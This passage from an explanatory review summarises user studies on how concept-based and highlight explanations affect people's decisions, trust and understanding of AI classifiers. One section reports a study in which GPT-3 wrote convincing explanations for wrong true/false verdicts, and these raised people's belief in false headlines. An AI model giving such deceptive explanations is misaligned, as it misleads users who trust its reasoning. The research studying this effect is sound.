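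In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the total of the player's cards. Seeing the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% when the model was accurate, and from 78.1% to 81.4% when it was less accurate. Letting people edit the concepts did not significantly increase the share further. Correcting concepts had improved models' labels when Koh and colleagues simulated the users, but real people's edits mostly did not improve the labels, except with the less accurate Blackjack model.

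Furby and colleagues also asked the players to rate the explanations. The highest score, 0.78 out of 1, came from a group that had seen concepts, but a group that had seen no explanations gave a score of 0.74. Each group had 13 people, so small differences mean little. Still, the questionnaire can't be measuring the quality of explanations very closely if people who saw none rated them almost as highly.

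The number of concepts matters too. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in a picture, then used those marks to work out which of four labels the explanation predicted the model would give.

| Explanation | Median time per picture | Present concepts that people recognised | Model's label predicted correctly |
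|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Ten example pictures, no concepts | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

People took longer to check longer lists of concepts, and they checked them less well. None of the lists worked much better than showing only pictures the model had assigned to each label. Most people (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64. At the rate people checked the longest list, checking all 112 bird concepts in Koh's model would take nearly three minutes per bird.

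Shorter explanations can also leave people dissatisfied. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) reports that several users of Merlin, a bird-identification app, complained that a map of the important regions in a picture shows what the system used but not why it mattered. A reason such as "because of its striped chest" comes closer to what they wanted.

DARPA's programme produced similar results. In 2021, Gunning and others wrote that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Bogani's results fit this, since the clearest signs of a benefit from editing came from the unfamiliar birds and the concepts that were easy to see.

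### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that GPT-3, a language model now long outdated, had written for true and false statements by completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." Nearly 1,200 people rated each of 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating.

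For news headlines, a wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

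The paper also reports that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because people who already lean towards the truth can't move much further towards it when they read an honest explanation. More encouragingly, people believed false headlines less when the explanation didn't logically support the verdict. So they were sensitive to whether a reason supported its conclusion, even if they couldn't tell whether the reason was true.

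It is easy to misjudge whether an explanation is true. The paper's table of examples lists as true the statement that the black box in a plane is black, and as deceptive the explanation that the box is painted bright orange so that searchers can find it. Flight recorders are orange. This may only be an error in the table.

Faithfulness is harder still for a user to judge, because the evidence for it is inside the system. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied faithfulness directly in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people irregular curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A coloured highlight marked the stretch that had supposedly decided the class. For one group the highlight matched the deciding stretch exactly, and for the others it overlapped that stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. After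 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 more.

Participants were right 69% of the time with fully correct highlights, 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. The drop from full overlap to 70% was clear, but the drop to 85% could have been chance. Even with perfect highlights, only 14 of 51 people could name peaks and valleys as what the AI used.

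So faithfulness did affect what people learned. But their ratings of the explanations, including how well they thought they understood the AI, correlated with their accuracy at predicting it only in the group with fully correct highlights.

Baer and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which explanations were plainly wrong. In one by Morrison and others, wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In another, by Spitzer and others, people classified buildings by architectural style with the help of an AI and written explanations. Those who got wrong explanations did worse both with the AI and afterwards without it.

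People react to flawed explanations in different ways. According to *AI Knows Best?* (2025), earlier research found that when an AI's answer is right but its explanation is flawed, most people try to reconcile the two instead of doubting the answer. They are more likely to doubt the answer if a picture and a text give conflicting explanations. But in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), where people checked chocolates for faults, some rejected the AI's correct report of a fault because it highlighted an intact spot.

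### Reasons that a user can check

In these studies, satisfaction and trust did not closely follow either faithfulness or soundness. Empty sentences raised trust, players rated explanations they had never received, and people benefited despite a mislabelled "crested head" detector. Better decisions depend more on whether the reason gives people something true and relevant to look for. This requirement is closer to soundness than to faithfulness, and a reason can meet it without being the one the system used.

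*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews earlier experiments and reaches a similar view. It argues that explanations rarely make a person and an AI together better than either alone, and do so only when they let people verify the answer. People can check an answer against a visible leg count, but most users can't check one against a list of 112 scores.

People also have to think that checking an explanation is worth the effort. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a theory by Vasconcelos and others that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. Someone sorting holiday photos may reasonably decide not to check. Designers can reduce the effort by showing a few visible concepts and marking where each one is in the picture, or they can make correct decisions matter more to people, for example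 by paying for them.

Such designs help users catch a false reason, such as "eight legs" for a moth with six. They would not expose the web layer, whose "eight legs" score responds to webs. A user who sees eight legs on a spider in its web finds nothing to correct, so exposing this fault requires an edited picture.

Letting people choose which parts of an image the model should focus on may not be enough either. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants who had this choice labelled 72.7% of the images correctly, compared with 73.6% for those who saw fixed predictions. Participants often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong.
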